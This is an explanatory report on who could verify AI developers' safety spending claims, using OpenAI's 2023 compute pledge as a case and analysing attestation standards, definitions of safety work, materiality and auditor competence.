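# Who Can Attest to AI Safety Spending: Auditor Competence, Independence, Liability and Oversight

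## Claims about AI safety spending and who checks them now

AI safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power that an AI developer puts into keeping its systems from causing harm. It covers research into making models do what people intend, tests for dangerous abilities and defences against misuse, though definitions vary in what else they include. Developers make claims about this spending to the public, to legislators and to the researchers they hope to hire. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed holding developers to a minimum, usually expressed as a safety spending ratio, which is spending on AI safety divided by a wider total such as the company's research and development budget or all of its computing power.

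A company can claim any safety spending ratio it likes unless someone outside can confirm it. Businesses and their investors have long used attestation to check claims. In an attestation, an independent practitioner signs a conclusion on whether another party's claim meets stated criteria. No AI developer appears to have obtained one for its safety spending. A pledge OpenAI made in 2023 illustrates what happens without one.

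### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Compute is computing power, in practice time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

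The promise is imprecise, partly because OpenAI didn't say how much compute it had secured by July 2023, or whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received. Because the total was fixed at that date, the promised compute also became a smaller share of OpenAI's capacity as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI had 100 units of yearly capacity in July 2023 and doubled its capacity every year, it could keep the promise by providing 20 units a year, which would be 20% of its compute at the start and 2.5% three years later.

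The schedule was also unclear. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation (Kahn, 2024), a person familiar with the team's work said the team never learned which schedule OpenAI meant. OpenAI could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years (a quarter as much), or 1 or 2% for the first three years with the bulk in the fourth.

It is also unclear from OpenAI's announcement who was to get the compute. In the opening lines, OpenAI dedicated it to "this effort", directly after introducing the new team. Later it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that "we expect many teams to contribute". It also described the team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, which suggests that the existing work was not supposed to count as part of the effort.

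By May 2024 Sutskever and Leike had both resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, then about 25 people. Half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team had never received close to 20%. It drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI had been making departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their equity if they criticized the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and would change it. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that the team got around 1 to 2%, on the oldest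 hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of their investigation.

In a letter of 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators asked Altman whether OpenAI still planned to honour the commitment. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that summer that it did, and that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman repeated the point in a social media post, which NDTV reproduced. The four versions of the promise differ in nearly every term that someone would need to check it.

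| Statement | Share of what | Over what period | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, opening lines (July 2023) | Compute "secured to date" | Four years to solve the problem; none given for the compute | "This effort", introduced together with the new team |
| Announcement, main text (July 2023) | Compute "secured to date" | "Over the next four years" | Superintelligence alignment, with "many teams" contributing |
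| Kwon's letter (2024) | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | Several years | Safety efforts across the company |
| Altman's post (August 2024) | "The computing resources" | None given | "Safety efforts across the entire company" |

Everyone here may be telling the truth. If safety work on ChatGPT counts, OpenAI could have been on course for 20% even while the Superalignment team was short of compute. Even the New Yorker's 1 to 2% is compatible with the back-loaded schedule that Kahn's source described, which gives OpenAI until July 2027 to deliver. The denials of compute look bad, and the announcement most naturally reads as promising most of the compute to the new team. But even with full access to OpenAI's records in 2024, a checker would have had no fixed rule for judging whether OpenAI was on track.

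Outsiders had no such records. OpenAI had published neither the total nor the split, so the only evidence was the accounts of anonymous staff on one side and the company's word on the other. The senators asked for a percentage only if OpenAI was not going to honour the pledge. Kwon answered that it would, which allowed the company to leave out the number, and it gave none.

### Proposals for a safety spending ratio

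Others have proposed ratios that would apply to more than one company. The best known is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least one third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. For comparison, the paper cited estimates that 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. Its definition of qualifying work is broad, including research on honesty, robustness and the inner workings of models, as well as work on reducing bias and defending society against misuse by others. A company could reach one third much more easily under this definition than under OpenAI's 2023 wording, which covered only superintelligence.

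Most of the newer proposals measure compute instead of money and are part of a debate about "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, set out options for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. It appeared in August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter on pacing. According to the economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the group's proposals include minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can see. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum user writing as ptd (2026) proposes devoting a quarter of compute to safety once models reach a set score on an index of AI capability. The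 25% is the midpoint of the 20 to 30% of capital costs that nuclear plants often devote to safety. This is weak support for the figure, since nothing suggests that reactors and language models need the same proportion, though OpenAI gave less justification for its 20%.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, to safety research and to outside customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports, ideally with government support. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) adds a cap on the share of compute that a company may use to make its models more capable. In its hypothetical disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to other research (including safety research) and 4% to safeguard classifiers,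 the programs that screen a model's traffic for misuse, while 7% is idle.

The safety spending ratio calculated from those figures depends on what is counted. Safety research is 4% of all compute, but 6% of research compute alone (4 out of 68). If the classifiers also count as safety, the share of all compute is 8%, and if customer use and idle chips are then left out of the total, it is 11% (8 out of 72). A company can therefore report anything from 4% to 11% for the same work on the same chips without making a false entry.

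False entries are also a problem. Under the full version of Dean and Larsen's (2026) plan, each company would log every job on its chips in a database, with the hours used, the user, the model and the type of work. They concede that a company under pressure could defeat the basic version, but argue that extra measures would limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, that error is tolerable for a cap on a category that stands at 64%, but it would make a minimum on safety research unworkable because it is larger than the entire 4%.

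All of this also assumes that people can tell safety work from other work. Gan notes that compute is easy to detect and count, but that separating safety research from capability research is harder, partly because good safety research can make a model more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define capabilities work so that reasonable experts would mostly agree on which projects count. They classify doubtful cases as capabilities work. They admit that the easiest definition to apply would include everything an AI company does, and that dropping their exemption for narrow safety work would make disputes easier to settle. A safety spending ratio can't drop that exemption, because the exempted work is what it measures.

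### What outsiders check today

None of these proposals is in force. What does exist, in the United States, is a voluntary agreement about controls. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

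- internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company acts on them.

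The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after a meeting with the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held the first meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for completing any work. The commitments remain voluntary, though Trump described the accord to reporters as morally binding.

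These auditors will examine models and controls. None of the four commitments covers how much a company spends on safety or what share of its compute goes to safety research. Auditing the controls wouldn't reveal this, because a company could spend a third of its budget on safety research and still have a monitoring system that fails, or spend 2% and have excellent controls. An auditor's report under the accord would therefore leave a claim like OpenAI's as unverified as it was in 2024.

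A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to include audited accounts in its stock-market filing, so that is the obvious place to look for an audited figure for safety spending. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed for a share offering on 26 October 2026. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that it calls consistent with its commitment to safety. In a passage that Gan quotes, it describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" shared between research, building models, customers and the company's own needs, and does not list safety separately. If any chip can do any job from one day to the next, suppliers' invoices don't show which part was for safety. This matters because the sums are large. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's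 compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so one percentage point is $8 billion.

The research group Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at other companies also has no category for safety. It divides the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and a remainder. MiniMax and Z.ai both published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Those accounts show, for example, that Z.ai spent $183 million of its $312 million in expenses in the first half of 2025 on compute for research and development.

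OpenAI also has audited accounts for 2025, which became public through the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting, not through a filing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. An accounting firm has therefore already examined totals that could serve as the denominator of a safety spending ratio, but nobody outside the company has examined the safety spending itself.

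### Who could do the checking

An attestation involves three parties. The company makes the claim and is responsible for it. The practitioner tests the claim against the criteria and signs a conclusion, with more or less confidence depending on how much testing the engagement requires. The users rely on the report because they can't inspect the company themselves. The people relying on OpenAI's pledge were the senators, the public, and the machine learning researchers whom OpenAI invited, in the same announcement, to apply for jobs on the team. No practitioner tested the pledge, so reporters with anonymous sources checked it as best they could.

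Three kinds of practitioner might fill that role. The first is a financial auditor, a licensed accountant or accounting firm bound by professional standards on evidence and independence. Financial auditors already test what companies spend and how they divide shared costs, but they may not be able to tell an alignment experiment from a product improvement.

Technical auditors are outside organisations that know machine learning and test AI systems. They would probably understand a list of research projects better than an accounting firm would. The accord's external evaluators are likely to come largely from this group. Technical auditors have no equivalent of the accountant's licence, although the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create one for private assessors of AI developers.

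An examiner is a public official with the legal power to inspect a company's records and question its staff, as bank supervisors do. The closest thing to an official examination of OpenAI's pledge was the senators' letter, which did not oblige the company to open its records.

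## What an attestation of safety spending would state

Whoever attested to the spending would have to sign a written conclusion about the company's claim, and accountants have detailed rules on what such a conclusion can contain. In the United States, the main rules are the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose sections carry the prefix AT-C. The international counterpart is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA based its general, examination and review sections on ISAE 3000, so the two have a lot in common.

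### What counts as an attestation

The AICPA defines an attestation engagement as an examination, a review or an agreed-upon procedures engagement on something another party is responsible for (CAMICO, *Definitions of terms relevant to attestation engagements*). An examination gives reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner only reports findings, and the IAASB doesn't class it as assurance. For a safety spending claim, the subject matter is the company's spending, the assertion might be "we spent 20% of our R&D budget on safety", and the criteria are the rules for what counts as safety and what counts as R&D.

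Among the American sections, AT-C 105 applies to every engagement, as the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) explains. The practitioner adds a section for the type of service (205 or 206 for an examination, 210 for a review, 215 for agreed-upon procedures) and sometimes one for the subject, such as 315 on compliance with laws and contracts. The AICPA has proposed rewriting sections 105, 205 and 210, and had received 23 responses by the end of June 2026, according to its *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026). The new text would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, so an attestation of safety spending before then would most likely follow the present sections.

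Under AT-C 205, the company measures its own spending and the practitioner tests the result. The AICPA's *Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements No. 21* (2020) added AT-C 206, under which the practitioner does the measuring. This would suit a developer that has never added up its safety spending. But American practitioners can't use AT-C 206 for compliance with regulations, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022). A company legally required to spend a minimum amount on safety would therefore have to calculate its spending first and have a reasonable basis for the figure.

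That article gives the example of an imaginary day care centre. The rules require two carers for every ten small children, but the centre advertises three for every eight, and its customers and regulators want confirmation. Its managers have no reasonable basis for a formal assertion, so the accountant cannot examine or review their claim and carries out agreed-upon procedures instead. An AI developer whose staff don't record which projects are for safety would be in the same position, however confident its managers were about the percentage.

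The audit of a company's accounts covers the financial statements as a whole and is a separate service from attestation, under separate standards, but the boundary isn't always clear. The IAASB leaves audits of "historical financial information" to other standards, and defines it as information in financial terms that comes mainly from the accounting system. A dollar figure for safety spending might qualify, though probably not if it depends mainly on researchers' labels for their own projects. A share of chip-hours would not qualify because it isn't in financial terms.

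Consultants differ from attesting practitioners in whom they work for. The IAASB describes consulting as work that is generally only for the client's use and benefit, with a scope agreed between consultant and client. A consultant could help a developer build a system for labelling safety projects and tell the developer's board that it works well. Under *AT Section 101*, an accountant who did only this should not issue a report giving outsiders assurance about the system. The section is an older AICPA text still used by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies.

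A certifier usually declares that a product, a person or a management system meets a standard, and the certificate holds until it expires or the certifier withdraws it. An attestation report covers one claim about one date or period. But the terms overlap. The standards body ASTM defines accreditation as a type of "third-party attestation", and the AICPA (2016) warned that state accountancy laws use "attest" with different meanings from its own. Almost any kind of statement might therefore satisfy a law that required only an "attestation" of safety spending. The Internal Revenue Service avoided this ambiguity in a procedure for companies that handle other firms' payrolls. According to NAPEO's *Attestation Requirements*, the procedure calls for an "examination level attestation" from a certified public accountant under the AICPA's standards.

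If no law or contract specifies the type of engagement, the choice depends largely on whoever hires the practitioner and on what users need, as the accounting firms' association CAQ (2022) told the PCAOB. For a voluntary pledge, the AI company would therefore mostly choose how thoroughly the practitioner checks it.

### Is the definition good enough?

Before accepting the work, a practitioner has to decide whether the criteria are suitable. The IAASB tests them for relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. The PCAOB's older text has four largely overlapping tests: objectivity, measurability, completeness and relevance. Most of the problems with safety spending concern measurability, which the IAASB calls reliability. Competent people who use the same criterion should ordinarily arrive at materially similar measurements. If a criterion is too subjective or vague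 for that, the PCAOB instructs the practitioner to decline the engagement.

Here are three definitions that a company or a legislature might plausibly write:

- Vague: "spending on making AI safe and beneficial".
- List of activities: "pay, computing and outside contracts for interpretability research, tests for dangerous capabilities, and classifiers that block misuse". (Interpretability is the study of how models work internally.)
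- Purpose: "the cost of projects whose main purpose is to reduce the risk that our models cause serious harm".

| Test | Vague | List of activities | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Unclear, because nobody can tell what it covers | Good if the list matches what readers care about | Good |
| Completeness | No rule for shared costs or mixed work | Misses kinds of work that researchers invent later | Covers new work, but has no rule for mixed projects |
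| Reliability | Fails | Best of the three | Doubtful, because it depends on intentions |
| Neutrality | The company can decide afterwards what to count | Depends on who wrote the list | Neutral wording, but the company supplies the evidence of purpose |
| Understandability | Readers will take it in different ways | Clear to people who know the terms | Easy to read, though "main" needs explaining |

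The vague definition can't support an attestation, and OpenAI's later wording for its pledge, "safety efforts happening across our company", is hardly better. A list would be the easiest to apply, but a company can get a high ratio by listing its existing product work, such as the safeguard classifiers in Larsen and Dean's hypothetical disclosure. The purpose definition comes closest to what the public wants to know, but practitioners could use it only if competent people mostly agreed on a project's purpose. Machine learning experts would have to judge whether they do.

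A workable definition would probably combine a list of activities with a test of purpose. A project could count if it belonged to a listed activity and its managers had recorded a safety purpose before the work began. For projects with two purposes, a fixed share of the spending could count, say half. Half is arbitrary and would be badly wrong for some projects, but two accountants with the same records would get the same figure.

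Under the PCAOB's text, criteria from expert groups that consult the public are ordinarily suitable, while the practitioner has to test a company's own criteria against the four attributes. Different criteria can pass that test for the same subject. Both standard-setters use the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. In the same way, two AI developers could both obtain a clean opinion on a ratio of 20% while one did half as much safety work as the other. An attestation covers whether the figure follows the company's chosen criteria, so readers could compare companies only if they all used the same criteria.

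Asking for less assurance doesn't make up for a bad definition of safety spending. The PCAOB and the IAASB both take the view that criteria too vague for an examination are also too vague for a review, which provides less assurance. The IAASB does allow an engagement that covers only the part of the subject with suitable criteria. A practitioner could, for example, attest to the total cost of three named research teams, with a warning that the report doesn't cover all safety spending.

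### What "we spent $600 million on safety" claims

Suppose a company announces: "We spent $600 million on safety last year, 20% of R&D." The sentence combines five claims:

- the company spent the money;
- the amount and the year are right;
- safety took a fair share of the costs it had in common with other work;
- the work was safety work;
- the work did some good.

An attestation can readily cover whether the company spent the money, how much it spent, and when. Payments leave traces in payroll records, invoices and bank accounts. Outside parties hold some of these records, and under the PCAOB's text, evidence from independent outside sources is stronger than evidence from inside the company. Assigning spending to a year can still be difficult. If a developer pays in December for computing that it uses in March, the criteria have to specify which year the cost belongs to.

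The criteria need to fix a method for allocating costs, because "fair" on its own is too vague to check. A practitioner can check whether a company divided the cost of its chips by logged hours, as its criteria require, and whether it allocated idle time the same way. There are reasonable arguments for allocating by hours used, hours reserved or budgets agreed in advance, but the choice could change reported safety spending by tens of millions of dollars.

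The definitions above are used to judge whether the work was safety work. An attestation can cover this if the criteria are suitable and the practitioner has enough technical knowledge to apply them, or hires someone who does. The evidence is weaker than for payments because nearly all of it comes from inside the company, in the form of project proposals, code and interviews with the researchers.

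A spending claim doesn't cover whether the work did any good. The IAASB defines a misstatement as a difference between the reported information and its proper measurement under the criteria. Discovering that a $50 million project achieved nothing wouldn't make the reported $600 million wrong, because the money was still spent. Practitioners can also attest to results, and the IAASB gives "value for money" as an example of a separate engagement. But that would need criteria for what counts as a result and evidence that the spending caused it, and research can take years to produce results. Users of a spending report would have to avoid treating it as evidence that the company's models are safe.

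When a claim has several aspects, the IAASB lets the practitioner give a separate conclusion on each, at different levels of assurance. A report could give reasonable assurance that the company spent the money and allocated shared costs by the agreed method, but only limited assurance that it classified the projects correctly. That seems more honest than a single opinion on the whole claim, as long as nobody quotes the reasonable-assurance conclusion without the limited one.

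### How errors move the ratio

Suppose R&D spending is $3 billion and the law requires a safety spending ratio of at least 15%, or $450 million. The company reports $600 million in safety spending, $150 million more than required.

An accountant finds that bookkeepers mistakenly charged $30 million of other research to safety. This is 5% of the safety figure, and removing it lowers the ratio from 20% to 19%. A machine learning expert then argues that another $200 million of the safety figure paid for dual-purpose work, which makes a model both safer and more capable, such as training it to follow instructions more faithfully. Removing this $200 million without correcting the bookkeeping error lowers the ratio from 20% to 13.3%, which means the company has broken the law.

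Shared computing can similarly distort the ratio of safety spending to R&D spending, even when every entry is correct. Suppose a company spends half of its $3 billion R&D budget on 750 million chip-hours at $2 each. Its safety teams use 90 million of those hours and spend $240 million on staff and everything else. The company values the safety teams' hours at $4 each, the price customers would have paid, but counts them at $2 in the R&D total. It therefore reports $600 million of safety spending, or 20% of R&D. If it used $2 in both places, safety spending would be $420 million and the ratio 14%. If it used $4 in both places, R&D would rise to $4.5 billion and the ratio would be 13.3%. The company meets the requirement only by using two prices, and $180 million of its reported safety spending is forgone revenue rather than money it spent.

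| Case | Safety spending | R&D spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $600 million | $3 billion | 20.0% |
| Bookkeeping error of $30 million corrected | $570 million | $3 billion | 19.0% |
| $200 million of dual-purpose work excluded | $400 million | $3 billion | 13.3% |
| Chip-hours at $2 throughout | $420 million | $3 billion | 14.0% |
| Chip-hours at $4 throughout | $600 million | $4.5 billion | 13.3% |

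Under the PCAOB's text, an error is material if it would influence a reasonable person, alone or together with other errors. When the law sets a minimum, the most obvious judgement an error could influence is whether the company met it, so materiality depends on how close the company is to the minimum. For a company reporting 20%, only an error of more than $150 million would change that judgement. A company reporting 15.2% has a margin of only $6 million, and an error of 1.3% in its safety figure could put it below the minimum. A fixed tolerance of 5% would be needlessly strict for the first company and far too loose for the second.

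Errors that are harmless separately can also add up. The ratio would be 15.7% with $130 million of misclassified work alone, 19% with the $30 million bookkeeping error alone, and 14.7% with both. A practitioner who planned the work around these numbers would spend relatively little time on invoices and most of it on classification and the price of computing. The practitioner also needs to know who will read the report, because people who use the ratio to compare companies might care about a single percentage point even when there is no doubt about whether a company meets the minimum.

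This assumes that the definition settles whether the $200 million counts as safety spending. If it does, and the company applied it wrongly, the $200 million is a material misstatement. If two competent experts could reasonably disagree about how the definition applies, there is no correct figure to check the company's against, and the practitioner should not have accepted the engagement.

### Three sentences a practitioner could sign

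The differences between the types of engagement are easiest to see in the statement the practitioner signs. The examples below follow the forms in the standards and assume a hypothetical law that defines safety spending.

| Engagement | What the practitioner could sign |
|---|---|
| Examination: reasonable assurance (AT-C 205) | "In our opinion, the company's statement that it spent $600 million on safety, 20% of R&D, is in accordance with the legal definition in all material respects." |
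| Review: limited assurance (AT-C 210) | "On the basis of our work, nothing came to our attention to make us believe that the statement departs materially from the legal definition." |
| Agreed-upon procedures (AT-C 215) | "We compared 100 payments from the safety ledger with bank records. 97 matched, two were for the wrong amount and one was from the previous year. We express no opinion on the total." |

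Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, according to the IAASB, partly because practitioners use samples, internal controls have limits, and much evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. In an examination of safety spending, the practitioner would look at how the company labels its projects and who can change the labels, test whether the controls over labeling work if the spending figure depends on them, and trace a sample of computing jobs back to project proposals.

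In a review, the same practitioner might interview the head of safety research, compare the safety share with the previous year's and with the number of staff, and look further only if something seemed odd. This would catch a safety budget that had tripled while the team stayed the same size, but it might well miss $200 million of product work that had been labelled as safety for years. The IAASB allows limited assurance to range widely, from just above "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance, so the practitioner has to summarise the work in the report and warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than in an examination.

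The sentence for agreed-upon procedures is the most concrete of the three and the easiest to misread. It contains no opinion on whether the payments were for safety work, and readers must judge for themselves whether 100 payments were enough and whether they were the right ones to check. It may still be the only honest option for a company that has just begun to track its safety spending, as it was for the day care centre.

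A legal minimum for safety spending adds a claim that the company complied, and practitioners' work on such claims comes under AT-C 315. According to *AT-C 315 Compliance Attestation*, a chapter of Wiley's guide to the standards, the section covers examinations of compliance and related agreed-upon procedures. That description does not mention reviews, and an earlier PCAOB rule prohibited practitioners from accepting a review of compliance. The treatment may differ if a company reports only its ratio and the law supplies only the method of calculation. The boundary was uncertain enough that the AICPA's standard-setters addressed it in *Interpretation No. 1 of AT-C Section 315* (2022). A legislature that wanted assurance on compliance would do best to ask for an examination.

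American securities brokers already obtain attestations of this kind. They must hold a minimum amount of capital, and under the PCAOB's *Attestation Standard No. 1* an auditor examines their compliance reports and gives an opinion with reasonable assurance. If a broker fell short, the auditor must give an adverse opinion, and the PCAOB applies this rule even when the broker's own managers found the problem. Accountants can therefore attest to a financial minimum set by law. The example applies only partly to AI developers, because a broker's figures come from its books and records, while a developer's books don't show whether an experiment was for safety.

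A report on safety spending could also lack a clean conclusion. If the legal definition clearly excluded the $200 million of dual-purpose work, the practitioner would probably give an adverse opinion. If the company refused to show its project proposals, the practitioner would have to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or resign. If the company announced that refusal in advance and the practitioner expected to be unable to give a conclusion, the practitioner would have to decline the engagement under the IAASB's rule, unless the law required accepting it.

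### How the AI Assurance Levels compare

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for checks on the safety and security of AI developers. The levels differ in how long the auditors stay, how much they see and how much deception by the company they could detect.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors could still miss |
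|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically weeks; use of the model and the company's written statements | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, compute allocation records, staff interviews | Long-running concealment and undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Years; cryptographic records of computing, any staff or documents the auditors find relevant | Collusion among several parties, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
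| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tests of hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The names are easy to confuse with the accountants' levels. "Limited assurance" at AAL-1 means a short look at one AI system, with the company's statements taken largely on trust. In accounting, it means less testing of a defined claim, whatever the claim is about. The example conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-1 resembles a review, in that the auditors "found no evidence" within three weeks that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Their example for AAL-2 is more like agreed-upon procedures, since the auditors report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release process.

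So an accounting firm could give reasonable assurance on $600 million of safety spending without examining a model, while an AAL-3 audit could examine the models and not the spending. Both kinds of work can cover computing power. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors see how the company allocates its compute, which is much of what a practitioner would need to check a compute ratio. At AAL-3 they could also rule out large undisclosed training runs, which would make it harder to understate the denominator. If a developer booked $1.2 billion of model training as the cost of serving customers, it would report R&D spending of $3 billion instead of $4.2 billion, and $600 million of safety spending would appear to be 20% of R&D instead of 14.3%.

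Brundage and colleagues also consider fraud more explicitly than the IAASB does. They expect audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 to catch honest errors but to be less likely to catch intentional deception. The IAASB's standard includes intentional misstatements in its definition and requires practitioners to ask about suspected fraud and stay sceptical, but it has no separate level of assurance for a company that is actively trying to deceive them. A developer under a binding minimum would have a motive to relabel other work as safety work, so it would be useful for a report on safety spending to state both the level of assurance and which records the practitioner saw.

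Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. Even $5 million would be less than 1% of the $600 million. Feasibility is a bigger problem. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately, expected AAL-2 by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 at the earliest.

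Even auditors with complete records would need a rule for how much of a dual-purpose job to count as safety spending, so more access wouldn't settle every dispute.

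## What financial auditors can and cannot judge

Whatever rule a company or legislature adopts for counting safety work, somebody has to apply it to thousands of payments, timesheets and computing jobs. The obvious candidate is an accounting firm, perhaps the one that already audits the developer's accounts. Most of the work would be familiar to the firm, except for deciding what the researchers were actually doing.

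### Competence and the duty to decline

The PCAOB requires practitioners to have "competence in the attest function", which means skill in planning tests of a claim, gathering evidence, judging whether the evidence is enough, and reporting the result. This skill carries over well from one subject to another, so someone who can sample a hospital's invoices can also sample an AI developer's.

The PCAOB's text separately requires the practitioner to have adequate knowledge of the subject matter. The practitioner can meet part of this requirement by using a specialist, but must know enough to explain the task to the specialist and evaluate the answer. The IAASB's ISAE 3000 similarly requires the partner who signs to be skilled in assurance and to understand the subject well enough to take responsibility for the conclusion. The team as a whole must have the competence the engagement needs, and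 the firm must be satisfied that it does before accepting the engagement. If the firm lacks that competence and can't bring it in, it must decline.

An audit firm could be competent to check payments but not to judge whether they count as safety spending. The firm itself decides whether it is competent, while also wanting to win the client.

Firms don't always decide well. In 1986 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that many accountants who checked federal grants did not understand the nature and importance of testing whether a recipient had followed the rules (GAO, *Single Audit Quality*, 2007). Grant rules are much closer to an accountant's training than machine learning is.

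### Following one researcher through the books

Suppose a developer counts $5 million for one researcher's work as safety spending. Pay and benefits make up $1 million, and the other $4 million is for experiments that used 2 million chip-hours at $2 each. The timesheets assign the whole year to a project called "honesty in language models", but the researcher spent it training the company's paid chatbot to make up fewer answers, because customers had complained.

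An accountant would probably begin by tracing the entries in the safety ledger to documents. They would check the salary against the employment contract, payroll record and bank transfer, and the chips against invoices from the cloud supplier, or purchase records if the company owns the hardware. This would expose an invented employee, an inflated salary or an invoice entered twice. Here everything matches, because the company did employ the researcher and pay for the chips.

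An accountant can find recorded costs that never existed by tracing ledger entries to the supporting documents. To find costs the company left out, the accountant has to trace bank payments and invoices to the ledger. Checking a safety spending ratio requires both, because a company can inflate the ratio by overstating safety spending or by leaving costs out of the R&D total. An accountant who traced only the safety ledger entries could find them all accurate and still miss omitted R&D costs that made the ratio far too high.

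Next, the accountant checks that costs entered in the weeks before and after the end of the year are in the right period. The accountant might move a bonus that the researcher received in February back to the previous year, but this check does not cover what the researcher did to earn it.

The accountant would then recompute the allocation of computing costs, confirming that two million hours at $2 an hour is $4 million. The accountant can check the $2 rate against the total cost of the cluster, and can add up the hours for all projects to make sure they don't exceed the hours the chips were running. The accountant can also test who is able to change a job's project label and whether anyone changed labels in bulk just before the year ended. But the label came from the researcher, or from a script the researcher wrote, when the job started. A log of chip numbers, users and hours would look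 much the same for a safety experiment and for a product improvement.

Timesheets are more direct evidence of the work. The accountant can compare them with holiday records, the manager's approvals and the computing logs, and can ask the researcher about them. These checks should reveal whether the researcher charged a week of holiday to the project. The project code leads to a proposal that the manager approved before the work began, and the proposal gives the purpose as "reducing deception by AI systems". That would satisfy the definition suggested earlier, which combined a list of activities with a safety purpose recorded in advance.

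The $5 million therefore passes every test. Forty researchers in the same position would account for $200 million, the amount of dual-purpose work that determined whether the company in the earlier example had met its legal minimum.

A sceptical accountant could find out more than this without knowing any machine learning. The product team's release notes might name the researcher's model. The budget might have come from the chatbot division, or the researcher's bonus might depend on subscriber numbers. Any of these would contradict the project code, and the accountant would have to investigate.

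The company could reply that honesty is a standard topic in AI safety, and that a chatbot with millions of users is the best place to study it. To decide whether this is true, someone would have to read the experiments and judge whether anyone could have learned from them how to make models honest, or whether the company only adjusted one product until the complaints stopped. Most accountants couldn't make that judgment, and neither could a second accountant reviewing the file.

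Legislators could avoid the problem by writing rules that need less judgement, such as one that excludes any project whose model the company sold within a year. An accountant could apply this rule by comparing two dates. But it would also exclude many of the most useful safety methods, which developers put into their products because they work.

### American audits of federal grants

The closest large body of evidence on accountants certifying that money was spent for a set purpose comes from US federal grants. State and local governments, universities, hospitals and charities that spend more than a certain amount of federal money must have a yearly "single audit". The auditor gives an opinion on the accounts, on a schedule of the federal money spent, and on whether the recipient followed the rules of each major programme. The last of these resembles an opinion on whether an AI developer's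 safety spending met a legal definition.

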